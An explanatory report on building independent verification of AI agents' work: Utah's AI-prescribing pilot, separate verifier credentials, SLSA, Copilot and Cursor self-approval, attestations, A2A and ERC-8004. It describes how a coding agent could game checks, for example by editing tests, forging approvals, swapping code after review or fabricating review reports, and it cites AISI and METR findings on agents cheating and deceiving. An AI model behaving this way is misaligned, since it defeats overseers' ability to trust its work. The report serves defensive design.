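Utah is trying an arrangement that gradually reduces physicians' checks on an AI prescribing system. Since October 2026, Nolla Health's system has been able to prescribe from a list of eight acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician must check each prescription for the first 100 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 400 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the prescriptions later. After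 that, a physician checks only a sample. HealthDay reports that this is at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample.

The early stages can rule out only fairly high error rates. If physicians find no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the upper limit is 0.6%. Both figures assume that each prescription is for a different patient, that physicians recognise every error, and that later patients resemble the early ones.

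In the last stage, a 10% sample misses nine in ten of the wrong prescriptions, however good the physician is, but it can reveal that errors are too common. The table shows how many prescriptions the AI would have to issue before a random 10% sample had a 95% chance of including at least one error.

| True error rate | Prescriptions in the sample | Prescriptions issued |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 590 |
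| 1% | 299 | 2,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 29,950 |

If the physician recognises only 70% of errors, the number issued in the middle row rises to about 4,270. Sampling weekly instead of monthly doesn't change these totals, but it lets the physician see a problem sooner.

Reviewing more cases doesn't help if the physician lacks the information needed to spot an error. A physician who works from the same photographs and questionnaire as the AI won't learn of a pregnancy that the patient didn't mention. Physicians may also anchor on the AI's choice if they see it before making their own. Nolla must report how often its AI and the reviewing physicians agree, according to Cybernews' *AI acne prescriptions in Utah start under review*. If the physicians see the AI's choice first, that figure will tend to overstate how often they would have chosen the same treatment on their own. The same caution applies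 to Doctronic's earlier Utah pilot for repeat prescriptions, in which the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that its AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

Ghanem expects sampling to catch more errors than individual approval when volume is high, because people who must approve everything stop looking. This is also a hypothesis without a direct test. A perfect reviewer who checks a 10% sample catches 10% of errors, so a hurried reviewer who sees every case needs to catch only slightly more than 10% to do better. Sampling does better if the hurried reviewer catches less than 10%, or if each error found in the sample leads someone to fix its cause and so prevents many more.

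Sampling is most justified when a single error does little harm and someone can correct it. Nolla's chief executive argues that acne creams mostly risk redness, dryness or peeling. The company must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, which can expose problems that the sample misses. In the refund library, A could reasonably sample for wrongly blocked refunds, since a shop can still pay those later. Duplicate refunds are harder to recover, so A should check for them before release.

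### What remains for people

Ghanem accepts that different models and fixed tools can supply much of the independence that people were supposed to provide. He argues that people should still decide what the specification requires, be accountable for the result, and be able to halt the system. None of these functions requires a person to approve every patch.

People share training and blind spots too. They read the same textbooks, and Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes while working apart. Ghanem argues that people need to be independent only of the machine they are checking, not of one another. This is a fair answer about reviewers, but it doesn't help if a reviewer and the machine share a misconception. Language models learned from what people wrote, so A's product manager may find "same customer, same amount" as natural a definition of a duplicate as A's agent does.

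The objection doesn't change who has the authority to decide the specification. A's refund policy is still for A and its customers to settle, however accurate a model is. But they may not notice that a decision is needed. Ghanem holds that checking an artefact against its specification cannot reveal that the specification itself is wrong. A model that also reads customer complaints might detect this, however, and could then ask the product manager to decide.

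Accountability depends even less on how people think, since a person can answer for a mistake that anybody would have made. It rests on current law and governance, which Ghanem acknowledges a jurisdiction could change. He adds that the accountable person needs real authority and enough information, competence and time. The Utah pilot shows why this condition matters. HealthDay reports that each prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it. The patient can hold that clinician responsible, but the name adds no check on a prescription the clinician never sees.

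Shared blind spots are most damaging to the power to halt the system. Ghanem argues that an attacker who compromises a model also compromises every check that runs on it, so the power to halt must lie outside the model. A simple program can trigger the halt, as long as a person chooses its thresholds and takes responsibility for them. But a person who knows the system only through the model's own reports will see no reason to stop it. To check the requests it received, C would need a separate source of information, such as the bank's record of refunds paid.

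Ghanem cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more reliable a machine is, the less practised people are when they have to take over. He therefore recommends regular drills that measure how long a halt takes. For the refund library, a drill would measure how long A takes to withdraw a patch from every shop that has installed it.

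## Why does a verifier need its own identity and credentials?

A's release system should publish or withdraw a patch only on orders from someone with the authority to give them. It identifies people and programs by their *credentials*, the secrets or signed documents that prove an identity or a permission. Examples are passwords and access tokens, which are strings of characters that a program sends with each request. If two programs send the same token, the release system can't tell them apart.

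Suppose A's coding agent and its AI reviewer run on one machine under one account, with a token that can read and change everything in the payment library. The reviewer is an excellent model from another vendor and shares few errors with the agent. The token still lets the agent get the flawed refund patch released without persuading the reviewer or hacking anything. The agent can submit the approval itself, and the log will show the account that the reviewer always uses. It can edit the test that expects two genuine €20 refunds to pay out €40, so that the test expects €20. It can let the reviewer approve a correct patch and then replace the code. It can also write a report of a review that never happened.

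### Cheating without an attacker

Separate accounts are useful even if A trusts its staff and its network, because an agent can misuse its access with no outsider involved. For example, an agent told to make the tests pass might edit a test because that was the quickest way.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for cheating in its evaluations of AI models. It counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI did not specifically prompt any model to cheat, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that read the transcripts may have missed some cases. NIST describes a form of cheating called *solution contamination*, in which an agent solves a test task with information it was not supposed to have. A's agent would be doing this if it found B's expected results in a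 shared folder and used them.

Rates from test scenarios don't carry over directly to ordinary patches. Still, an agent that cheated on one task in a hundred would cheat about ten times in a thousand tasks, which a busy agent may finish quickly. A also can't assume that the rate will stay the same after an upgrade. This uncertainty matters much less if the agent has no permission to edit the tests.

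Records help too, as long as the agent cannot rewrite them. Some of the agents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* deceived their users, but none took effective steps to erase the evidence from logs.

### Building a separate verifier for the refund patch

Suppose that laboratory B checks the patch, and that A and B want to close off all these routes. The table lists seven measures they could take. Each still requires trust in certain people, whom the last column names.

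| Measure | What the author could do without it | Who could still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for the verifier | Approve the patch under the verifier's name | Whoever decides which program gets which identity |
| Short-lived credentials from outside the authoring pipeline | Reuse a token it finds in a log | A thief who acts before the token expires |
| Read-only access to the artefact | Trick the verifier into changing the code | Administrators of the repository |
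| Tests the author cannot write to | Change an expected result | Whoever controls which tests run |
| A signing key the author cannot reach | Forge a verdict | Administrators of the signing service |
| A verdict that names the exact version | Swap the patch after the check | Whoever can switch off the comparison |
| An approval that lapses when the code changes | Add code to an approved patch | Whoever can switch off the rule |

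A verifier can get its identity through SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. SPIFFE gives identities to *workloads*, or running programs, much as a login identifies a person. Each identity is a name that looks like a web address, with the organisation's domain followed by the program's name.

SPIRE, software that implements the framework, keeps a list of registered workloads on a server and runs a small helper program on each machine. When B's verifier starts, it requests its identity from the helper without giving a password. The helper gets details about the verifier from the operating system, such as which user account it runs under and which software image it came from. If these details match an entry on the list, the verifier receives a certificate valid for perhaps an hour and gets a new one before it expires.

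Nobody then has to store a password in a file where A's agent might find it. But anyone who can edit the list can register the coding agent as the verifier, so B should run the server itself, or at least make sure nothing in A's authoring pipeline has administrator rights on it.

B's verifier also needs permission to read A's code. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that lending passwords to AI agents, a habit that has spread quickly among their users, makes it impossible to tell who did what. With OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting limited access, an engineer at A can instead authorise the verifier at A's authorisation server. The verifier then proves its own identity there and receives a token that lets it read this one repository for, say, fifteen minutes. The repository checks the token on each request and refuses any attempt to write.

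An OAuth extension called token exchange can issue a token that names both the engineer who gave permission and the verifier using it. This is *delegation*, and the log shows both parties. If the verifier used the engineer's login instead, which is *impersonation*, the log would show only the engineer.

Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, and a program can make many requests in fifteen minutes. NIST therefore also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the verifier signs each request with a private key that stays on its own machine. A thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

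B can protect the tests by keeping them in its own repository, together with the settings that decide which tests run, since an author who could skip a test wouldn't need to edit it. But this isn't enough, because B has to run the author's code on its own machine to test the patch. The patch can alter the test results if it runs in the same process as the tests, and it can read the verifier's credentials if it runs under the verifier's account. B should run the library in a sealed environment that contains no credentials, and send the refund requests and count the payouts from outside it.

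B then signs its verdict with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key, including a shop such as C, can confirm that B's key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the verdict since. The key should be kept in a separate signing service that accepts requests only under the verifier's identity. A patch that escaped from the test environment might then obtain false signatures while it controlled the verifier, but it couldn't copy the key and use it later. If A owns the machines, its administrators may be able to reach both the verifier and the signing service, although some processors can produce signed evidence of the software they are running.

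The verdict should identify the patch by its hash, which changes if anyone alters even a single character. The release system compares that hash with the hash of the version it is about to publish. If A's agent has changed the code since the check, the hashes don't match and the approval lapses without anyone having to cancel it.

It matters which hash B signs. Git, the usual system for tracking versions of code, calculates each saved version's hash from the files, the date, the message and the previous version. When A combines several small changes into one before release, the files may be identical to those B checked, but the hash will be new. B can avoid a false alarm by also recording the hash of the files alone. But if A's staff have changed other parts of the library in the meantime, the mismatch is a real warning that B has never tested the combined code.

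Lapsing approvals also have a weakness, because the author can keep requesting new reviews. Suppose an AI reviewer has a 20% chance of passing a particular flawed patch, and its verdicts are independent between runs. If A's agent makes a trivial edit and requests five reviews, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval. That chance is lower if the verdicts vary less between runs, but never below 20%. B should keep every verdict, including rejections, and the release system should require someone to investigate any patch that passes only after several rejections.

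### NIST's project on agent identity

Most of these standards were in use before AI agents became common, and it is not obvious how well they fit. In February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out a possible NIST project to apply SPIFFE, OAuth and other existing standards to agents. They asked for comments by 2 April on questions such as these:

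- What information does an agent's identity need to contain, and should the identity be permanent or last only for one task?
- How can an agent prove that it has the authority to do a particular thing?
- How can a company give an agent the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do?
- How can a company keep tamper-proof logs that link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them?

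One of the project's possible demonstrations would involve agents that develop and release software, which is close to A's situation. The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources but covers agents inside a company, so it would help A separate its own reviewer from its own coding agent. It is less clear whether the project would cover B's verifier, which is external but works under a contract.

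The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In one response, the digital identity company Spruce Systems (2026) argued that every agent must have a unique identifier. It proposed attaching the identity and permissions to the environment in which the agent runs, the way a company allocates storage or network access. This is practical, but it gives one model running in two environments two identities.

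NIST has since published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and now takes feedback continuously. The project page from its cybersecurity centre, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". NIST plans a demonstration project and intends to produce a practice guide with working examples. For now, companies have the older standards and NIST's general advice.

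In the same advice, NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests learn to click "allow" without thinking, and that an agent able to ask its user questions could ask for a password. Either could undo the separation that A and B have built, because a person would be giving the author the permission it lacks.

### SLSA's rules for review

Technical separation does not determine who must approve a change. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a security standard for software production, specifies this in its source track, which has four levels and covers how each version of the source code was created.

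| Level | Main requirement | What it would tell C about A's library |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version control | Which exact version C has |
| 2 | A preserved history, with a record made at the time of each change | Who changed the code, and when |
| 3 | Continuous enforcement of A's own rules | That A did not suspend a rule, such as mandatory tests, for this version |
| 4 | Agreement by two trusted people on every change | That no one person could have slipped the patch in alone |

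Level 3 of SLSA's *Source* addresses cases where an administrator turns a rule off, merges a change and turns the rule back on. A can claim a control only from the version at which continuous enforcement began. If A merges anything while the control is off, the period of continuous enforcement starts again.

At Level 4, the two people who agree may be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human authorised by the organisation, so neither A's agent nor an AI reviewer counts. If the agent uploads the refund patch under its own identity, two people must review it, but if it uses an engineer's account, the record shows a human uploader and one more person seems to be enough. A company that gives its agents their own identities therefore faces a stricter requirement than one that lets them impersonate staff.

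The approval must cover the final version, so changes made during the review need review too. It also applies only to the context it was given for. If A's staff approved the patch for an experimental version of the library, they would have to review it again for the version that shops install, except in well-understood automatic merges.

SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a *trusted robot* from a policy, for example by allowing it to merge changes that two people have not reviewed. Its examples are Dependabot, which updates the outside packages that a project uses, and programs that copy code between repositories. An earlier working draft defined a trusted robot as automation that has an authentic identity and the organisation's authorisation to propose or approve changes. The later definition does not mention approval, limits the robot to explicitly defined contexts, and requires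 that nobody can unilaterally influence its identity or code.

That last condition is difficult for a language model to meet. Even if A's agent can't change the reviewer's program, it may be able to change the instructions the reviewer reads. SLSA's definition doesn't specify whether instructions count as code. They should, because a sentence in an instruction file can change a model's verdict as effectively as a line of code can.

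### Can Copilot approve what Copilot wrote?

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, has had to decide how much an AI's approval should count. Its Copilot product includes a *cloud agent*, which writes changes, and a separate code reviewer. Many repositories require at least one approval before anyone can merge a pull request.

An engineer at A who asks Copilot to write the refund patch can approve the pull request, but GitHub does not count that approval towards the required number. Without this rule, one person could get code into the library without anyone else's approval by having an agent write it. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that the rule is meant to ensure an independent review.

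On 1 September 2026, GitHub began letting Copilot's reviewer give a required approval for a pull request. The feature is in public preview and off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and choose which file paths Copilot may approve. New commits cancel the approval.

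Whether Copilot may approve its own agent's work depends on several rules. GitHub states in its documentation that Copilot's approval satisfies the requirement "the same way a teammate's approval would". Neither that page nor the announcement of the September change excludes pull requests from the cloud agent, but neither expressly includes them. Five days before that change, GitHub (2026) announced that the reviewer would give those pull requests a full review instead of a limited one. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* requires approval from "another reviewer", without specifying a person. Microsoft's page does require human approval for Copilot's pull requests, but it predates the September change.

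On this wording, an approval from Copilot seems to count for a change that Copilot wrote. A can check this with a harmless change in a test repository. If the approval counts, and A requires only one, an engineer could ask Copilot for a patch, get Copilot's approval and merge the patch. The rule that discounts the engineer's own approval would still apply, but it would no longer guarantee that a second person had reviewed the patch.

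The reviewer reads its instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes. GitHub explains that this lets developers try out new instructions before merging them, but it also lets the author edit the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request as the code. The reviewer and the cloud agent use the same connections to outside tools. They also share a setup file by default if A has configured one for the agent, though A can create a separate one for the reviewer. In July GitHub (2026) separated the two programs' network settings.

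According to GitHub, the cloud agent by default asks the same reviewer for a "second opinion" before it finishes, and tries to fix whatever the reviewer finds. By the time the reviewer decides whether to approve the work, the agent has already adjusted it to the reviewer's comments, so the remaining flaws will tend to be those the reviewer misses. The reviewer also skips some files, including lists of outside packages, so it would not check such a list even if the refund patch had added a malicious package to it.

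GitHub can run automated *workflows*, such as tests, whenever somebody changes the code, and these may have access to secret keys. A person must normally approve the workflows for Copilot's changes before they run. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting, available since March, that lets administrators skip this step to get test results sooner. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access or reach the secrets. If A kept a signing key among those secrets, the author could reach it.

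A sensible configuration would let Copilot approve documentation changes but require a named person to approve changes to the refund code, the package lists and the reviewer's instruction files.

### Two accounts, one operator

In the forum thread *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a user of Cursor, an AI coding tool, describes an automation that approves low-risk pull requests and assigns people to riskier ones. It could not approve pull requests from other Cursor automations, which the user most wanted it to handle. The user asked whether Cursor could use different identities for creating and reviewing pull requests.

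According to the reply, GitHub doesn't let an account approve a pull request it opened, and all Cursor automations use one account. The user could either connect a personal GitHub account, so that the pull requests appeared under the user's name while the approvals still came from Cursor's account, or set up a separate GitHub app to do the approving. Cursor also had a request on its list to make the identities configurable.

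Either workaround satisfies GitHub's rule without adding anyone who could disagree with the change. The first also makes the record less accurate, because it names a person as the author of a change that an automation made. The user's aim was reasonable, since few documentation fixes need a colleague's attention, but an openly declared exception, like SLSA's for trusted robots, would save as much work and let C see that nobody had reviewed the change.

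Vendors have a commercial reason to remove such obstacles. Reid_Greer reported in *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs* that Cursor's approval agent had refused a pull request from Cursor's own cloud agent. Bugbot, Cursor's automated reviewer, had passed the change but left no comment, and the approval agent's policy required one. Cursor reasonably fixed this bug, then asked whether clean pull requests from its cloud agent were now getting automatic approval. As a result, one company's products can write, check and approve a change.

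The table compares five arrangements, assuming that A's repository requires one approval and that Copilot's approvals are on. The SLSA column covers only the two-person rule at Level 4.

| Who writes the patch | Who approves it | Meets GitHub's approval rule | Meets SLSA's two-person rule | Verifier has a different operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Cursor automation | Another Cursor automation, same account | No | No | No |
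| A Cursor automation, under an engineer's name | A Cursor automation, Cursor's account | Yes | No | No |
| Copilot, at an engineer's request | Copilot's reviewer | Apparently yes | No | No |
| Copilot, at an engineer's request | The engineer and a colleague | Yes | Yes | No |
| A's agent | B's automated verifier | Yes | No | Yes |

Someone applying SLSA's rule could not detect the second arrangement from the account names alone, because the record shows a human author. But the rule requires a second person, and an automation cannot fill that role. The arrangement in the last row fails SLSA's rule because no person takes part, even though the verifier belongs to a different organisation. Neither rule gives C a full picture, so C also needs to know who operates each account, who can change its settings and which model runs behind it.

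The last of these can be hard to find out. GitHub uses a mix of models for Copilot's reviews and doesn't let customers switch models, so A can't choose a reviewer model different from the one that wrote the patch. Even in the last row, B may have built its verifier on the same model as A's agent. The verifier may then miss the same flaw as the agent, even though B's identity is genuine, its key is safe, the hash matches and the approval is current.

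Separate identities do let C measure this problem. If every verdict carries the verifier's name and the hash of the patch, C can later match verdicts to the faults that shops report and estimate how often this verifier misses this author's errors. But B can replace its model and keep the same account name and key, so each verdict should also record the model and its version.

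## How can one organisation rely on another's verdict?

Suppose laboratory B has tested the refund patch and recorded a pass. Shop C did not see the tests and has never dealt with B. It receives only a signed file, which may have come through A, the company that gains most from a pass. C needs to know whether B issued the verdict, whether the verdict applies to the code C is about to install, and how far to trust B's judgement. Cryptography can help a great deal with the first two questions but not with the third.

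### What an attestation contains

An *attestation* is a signed statement that a named verifier checked a precisely identified artefact and reached a stated result. One common format comes from in-toto, an open-source project that secures the steps of software production. SLSA's *Software attestations* calls the outer layer an envelope, which holds a message and a signature. The message is a statement, which in-toto's *Statement layer specification* describes as binding the attestation to particular artefacts. The statement lists each artefact's hash and contains the *predicate*, the actual claim, such as a test result.

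SLSA, the software production standard, has a predicate for verdicts called a verification summary. It lets a relying party accept somebody else's check without reading all the evidence behind it. B could fill in the main fields, which SLSA's *Verification summary* defines, like this:

| Field | B's entry for the refund patch | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of the compiled library | Yes |
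| Verifier | A web address that identifies B's payment-code verifier | Yes |
| Time verified | 3 December 2026, 14:05 UTC | Yes |
| Resource | The library's address in A's package store | Yes |
| Policy | Address of the refund specification, and its hash | Address only |
| Input attestations | A's signed record of how it built the library | No |
| Result | PASSED | Yes |
| Verified levels | REFUND_TESTS_4 | Yes |

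The last field is meant for SLSA's own security levels, which don't show whether refunds work. SLSA also allows custom values there, as in this example, but B and C must agree on what such a value means.

The policy's hash is worth including even though it is optional. Without it, someone could edit the policy after B's check, and the attestation would point to rules that B never applied. Macaron, a checking tool from Oracle, avoids this by copying the whole policy into the summary. But the schema in Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* identifies the software by a package address and shows no hash for it, so C could not tell from such a summary alone whether someone had since replaced the file at that address.

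### What C checks, and in what order

C should start with the signature, because anybody could have written the rest of the file.

1. Does the signature match a key or identity that C already accepts?
2. May that signer speak for this verifier? SLSA requires relying parties to accept only specific pairs. Google may sign for its own deployment service, for example, but GitHub may not.
3. Is this the kind of claim C needs? A record that B ran some tests is not a record that the patch passed.
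4. Does the hash match the file? C must calculate the hash from the file it will install, not copy it from A's download page.
5. Is this the right product? A genuine verdict on A's invoicing library is no use here.
6. Did B apply the right policy? An old specification might not mention repeated refunds.
7. Is the result a pass, at the level C requires?
8. Is the verdict recent enough, and was the signer's key valid when B signed?
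9. Has B withdrawn the verdict since?
10. Did B rely on anything that A also used or supplied?

Once somebody at C has written down the acceptable values, C can use a program to answer all of these questions except the last. Today's attestations rarely contain the information needed to answer that one.

### How C comes to trust B's key

A *trust anchor* is a key or body that C accepts without further proof and uses as its basis for trusting others. C could get B's key in four main ways.

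| Arrangement | How C gets B's key | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct agreement | From B, under a contract | Every pair of organisations needs its own agreement |
| Common root authority | From a certificate signed by an authority that C accepts | An intruder at the authority can impersonate any laboratory |
| Federation | From a signed list of members that the federation publishes | One careless admission affects every relying party |
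| Open registry | From an entry that B created itself | An impostor can create an entry too |

Direct agreements are the easiest to understand and probably the safest, but 20 laboratories and 500 shops would need 10,000 of them. With a root authority or a federation, each laboratory registers once. A federation's list can also limit what each member may vouch for, so that B's key is valid for payment software but not for medical devices. The European Union has a similar system for electronic signatures, in which each member state publishes a list of the providers it supervises.

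In-toto ties a claim to a file, and SLSA's summary gives the claim a standard form, but C still has to decide whose signature to accept. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, helps with this. B's verifier logs in through an identity provider and creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links the public key to that login. The verifier signs the attestation, deletes the private key and records the signature in a public log. A trusted timestamp shows that the verifier signed while the certificate was valid.

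B then has no long-lived signing key for a thief to copy, although a thief who takes over B's login can still sign as B. To check a signature, C needs Sigstore's root keys and the exact identity it expects B to use. If C doesn't check the identity, a stranger with their own account can supply a signature that looks valid.

### What DigiNotar's failure taught the web

The web has relied on root authorities for decades. When a browser opens a bank's website, the site sends a certificate in which an authority confirms that a particular key belongs to the site's domain. Each browser comes with a list of authorities it accepts. In 2011, almost any of them could issue a certificate for any website.

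That summer an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for all of Google's domains. In July DigiNotar discovered the break-in and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and did not warn the public. In late August a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of acceptable keys for Google's sites. Investigators later identified about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, that had received the false certificate when connecting to Google.

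The intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's records, so nobody could be sure of having found every false certificate. Browser makers therefore stopped accepting all certificates from DigiNotar, including many genuine ones, some of which the Dutch government used. The company was bankrupt within a month of the public report.

The main technical response was *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs proposed by Google engineers and published as a specification in 2013. Authorities submit their certificates to the logs, and since 2018 Chrome has generally rejected new certificates that lack proof of submission.

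Each log is a tree of hashes. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. A change to any entry changes the root. To prove that a log of n entries contains a particular certificate, the operator supplies about log₂ n hashes, or 30 for a billion entries. A similar proof shows that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's, so the operator can't delete entries without detection. Observers also need to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could keep two logs and show different people different ones.

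A log lets the victim of a false certificate find out about it, though it doesn't stop an authority from issuing one. In September 2015 Google discovered through the logs that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

Sigstore similarly records signatures in a public log. If C accepts only logged verdicts, someone who takes over B's login has to publish each forged verdict where B can see it. B will catch these forgeries only if it regularly checks the log for verdicts it did not issue. If B also logs its rejections, C can see how many came before a pass. Logging does not show whether a verdict is right.

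### Verifiable Credentials use different names

*Verifiable Credentials*, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a more general format for signed claims about people, organisations or things. Version 2.0 dates from May 2025. An *issuer* signs a claim, a *holder* keeps it and presents it when needed, and a *verifier* checks the presentation.

If A passes B's verdict to C in this format, B is the issuer, A is the holder and C is the verifier. "Verifier" has a narrower sense here, because C only checks that the credential is authentic and still valid, while B tested the patch.

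The format is particularly useful for claims about B itself. An accreditation body could issue B with a credential for testing payment software, and B could present it to C along with the verdict. C would still have to decide which accreditation bodies to accept as trust anchors.

### Signed agent cards in A2A

C might have an AI agent search for a laboratory. *Agent2Agent* (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is an open protocol that lets agents from different organisations find one another and delegate tasks. A year later, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported support from Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. The first stable version came out in March 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes production use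 in finance and supply chains, and between Huawei's phone assistant and other companies' apps.

An *agent card* is a file at a standard web address that lists an agent's name, skills, contact address and login requirements. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* explains how to sign one. The signer removes certain default values and any existing signatures, then puts the rest into a canonical form, with a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that different programs produce identical bytes. The signer then signs those bytes and adds a header that identifies the key. To check the signature, a client prepares the card the same way and verifies the signature against the resulting bytes.

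According to *Card signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, a signature stays with the card when it is stored or passed through a registry. An encrypted web connection protects the card only in transit. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that signing is optional and that an unsigned card still conforms to the protocol. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that clients check at least one signature before they trust a card.

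Even a valid signature may not prove that B issued the card, because the card's header can include the web address of the public key. An impostor could register a domain that resembles B's, publish a card under B's name, sign it with a new key and direct clients to that key. The signature would be valid. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that signing protects the card's integrity, while the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. This is more accurate than the Linux Foundation's description of signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". A2A has no standard registry to help clients decide which organisations to trust, so C needs its own list of accepted keys.

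Even B's genuine card could mislead C's agent. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, describe ten ways to manipulate an agent through a card, including unsupported accuracy figures and hidden instructions. When they tested language models as detectors, the best one caught 97.0% of the manipulations inserted into real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless cards. On a set of artificial cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the manipulations, so this defence depends heavily on C's choice of model.

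Public use is still small. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found only 310 agent cards when they probed 36.1 million internet domains. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found cards from 65 organisations, but a client following the standard could read cards from only ten of them. Neither search would have found cards on private company networks, where much of the production use may be.

A2A defines no special role for validators, so it has no rule about their independence. Its agent card also has no standard field for the model behind the agent, a gap that a developer raised in the *ERC-8004* discussion on an Ethereum forum.

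### The three registries of ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a draft standard that defines three open registries for AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together.

| Registry | What it records | Who can write to it | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A transferable token that points to a description of the agent | Anyone can register an agent | Live since January |
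| Reputation | Scores from clients | Anyone except the agent's owner and operators | Live since January |
| Validation | Requests for checks, and validators' answers | The agent's owner or operator, and the validator they name | Test networks only |

The validation registry comes closest to what C needs. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the owner or operator of A's agent would submit the address of a chosen validator, a link to the work and usually a hash of it. The validator would return a score from 0 to 100 and could add a link to its evidence.

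But this registry is not in official use. In April, QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it only on test networks. In September, Singh (2026) wrote in *What is ERC-8004?* that its developers had withdrawn it to rework it with specialists in secure hardware. Companies that want validation have to arrange it through individual providers.

The standard does not require a validator to be independent of the agent it checks. The agent's side chooses the validator, and nothing in the text prevents it from naming an address it controls. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) allowed agents to hold several roles at once "without restriction". The standard also leaves penalties for dishonest validators to separate schemes.

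One such scheme is AgentChain, which its developers describe in the *ERC-8004* forum thread. An agent does a computation and deposits money as a guarantee. Others then have at least 24 hours to dispute the result. If someone does, the two sides repeatedly narrow their disagreement until one step is left, which takes 11 rounds for a computation of four billion steps. A program checks that step, and the loser forfeits the deposit. The developers have run a trial request on a test network.

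Rerunning the agreed computation can show that the agent ran it correctly, but not that it was a good way to write a refund patch. If a validator reruns A's model with the same input and settings, it may well get the same flawed patch and give it a score of 100. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an output have the same limitation. A validator can therefore be a separate organisation with its own money at stake and still provide no independence of error. The standard also permits "trusted judges", and B could act as one by running its own tests.

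The live registries contain many entries but little useful evidence. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 pieces of feedback on 26 networks. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 173,473 registrations on three of the main networks up to 13 May. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

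Reputation scores are no better as a guide to choosing a validator. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each network came without evidence that the reviewer had ever used the agent. Reviewers can also give almost any number as a score. If an agent has n scores with an average of m, the single score that would move the average to τ is

(n + 1)τ − nm

Without a maximum score, a single score of 5,040 would raise the average of a validator with 99 scores from 40 to 90. With a maximum of 100, it would take 495 perfect scores. But most agents have very few scores, so one perfect score would be enough to raise the typical agent's average to 90. Submitting that score on Base costs about a quarter of a US cent.

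Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as probable *Sybils*, multiple accounts under one person's control. They looked for accounts that had received their first money from the same source. Strangers can also share a source, so this isn't proof, but the largest groups repeated the same scores and labels across many agents. Without the flagged reviewers, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no feedback.

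The reputation registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get round this by using a new account. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) observes that a registry entry means only as much as it costs to create. Established identities can also be sold, and Singh notes that the reputation passes to the buyer with the token. If B sells its identity, C might still think it is dealing with B.

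### Why trust does not chain safely

Suppose C has the right key for B, every signature is valid, and B is honest and competent. B tests the patch with 50,000 realistic refund requests supplied by A. Before handing them over, A removed apparent duplicates, which it defined as requests with the same customer and amount. The data therefore never include two genuine refunds of €20 to one customer, and the flawed patch passes every test.

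Suppose organisation C trusts laboratory B's verdict without knowing that B relied on data from organisation A. C is then relying on A as well. Attestations from other laboratories would not help if those laboratories used the same data, and a model or tool from A could create the same problem.

To notice this, C would need B's attestation to disclose the following:

| What B discloses | What C could notice |
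|---|---|
| The model, version and developer of each AI reviewer | The reviewer uses the same model as A's agent, or a close relative |
| The source and hash of all test data | The data came from A |
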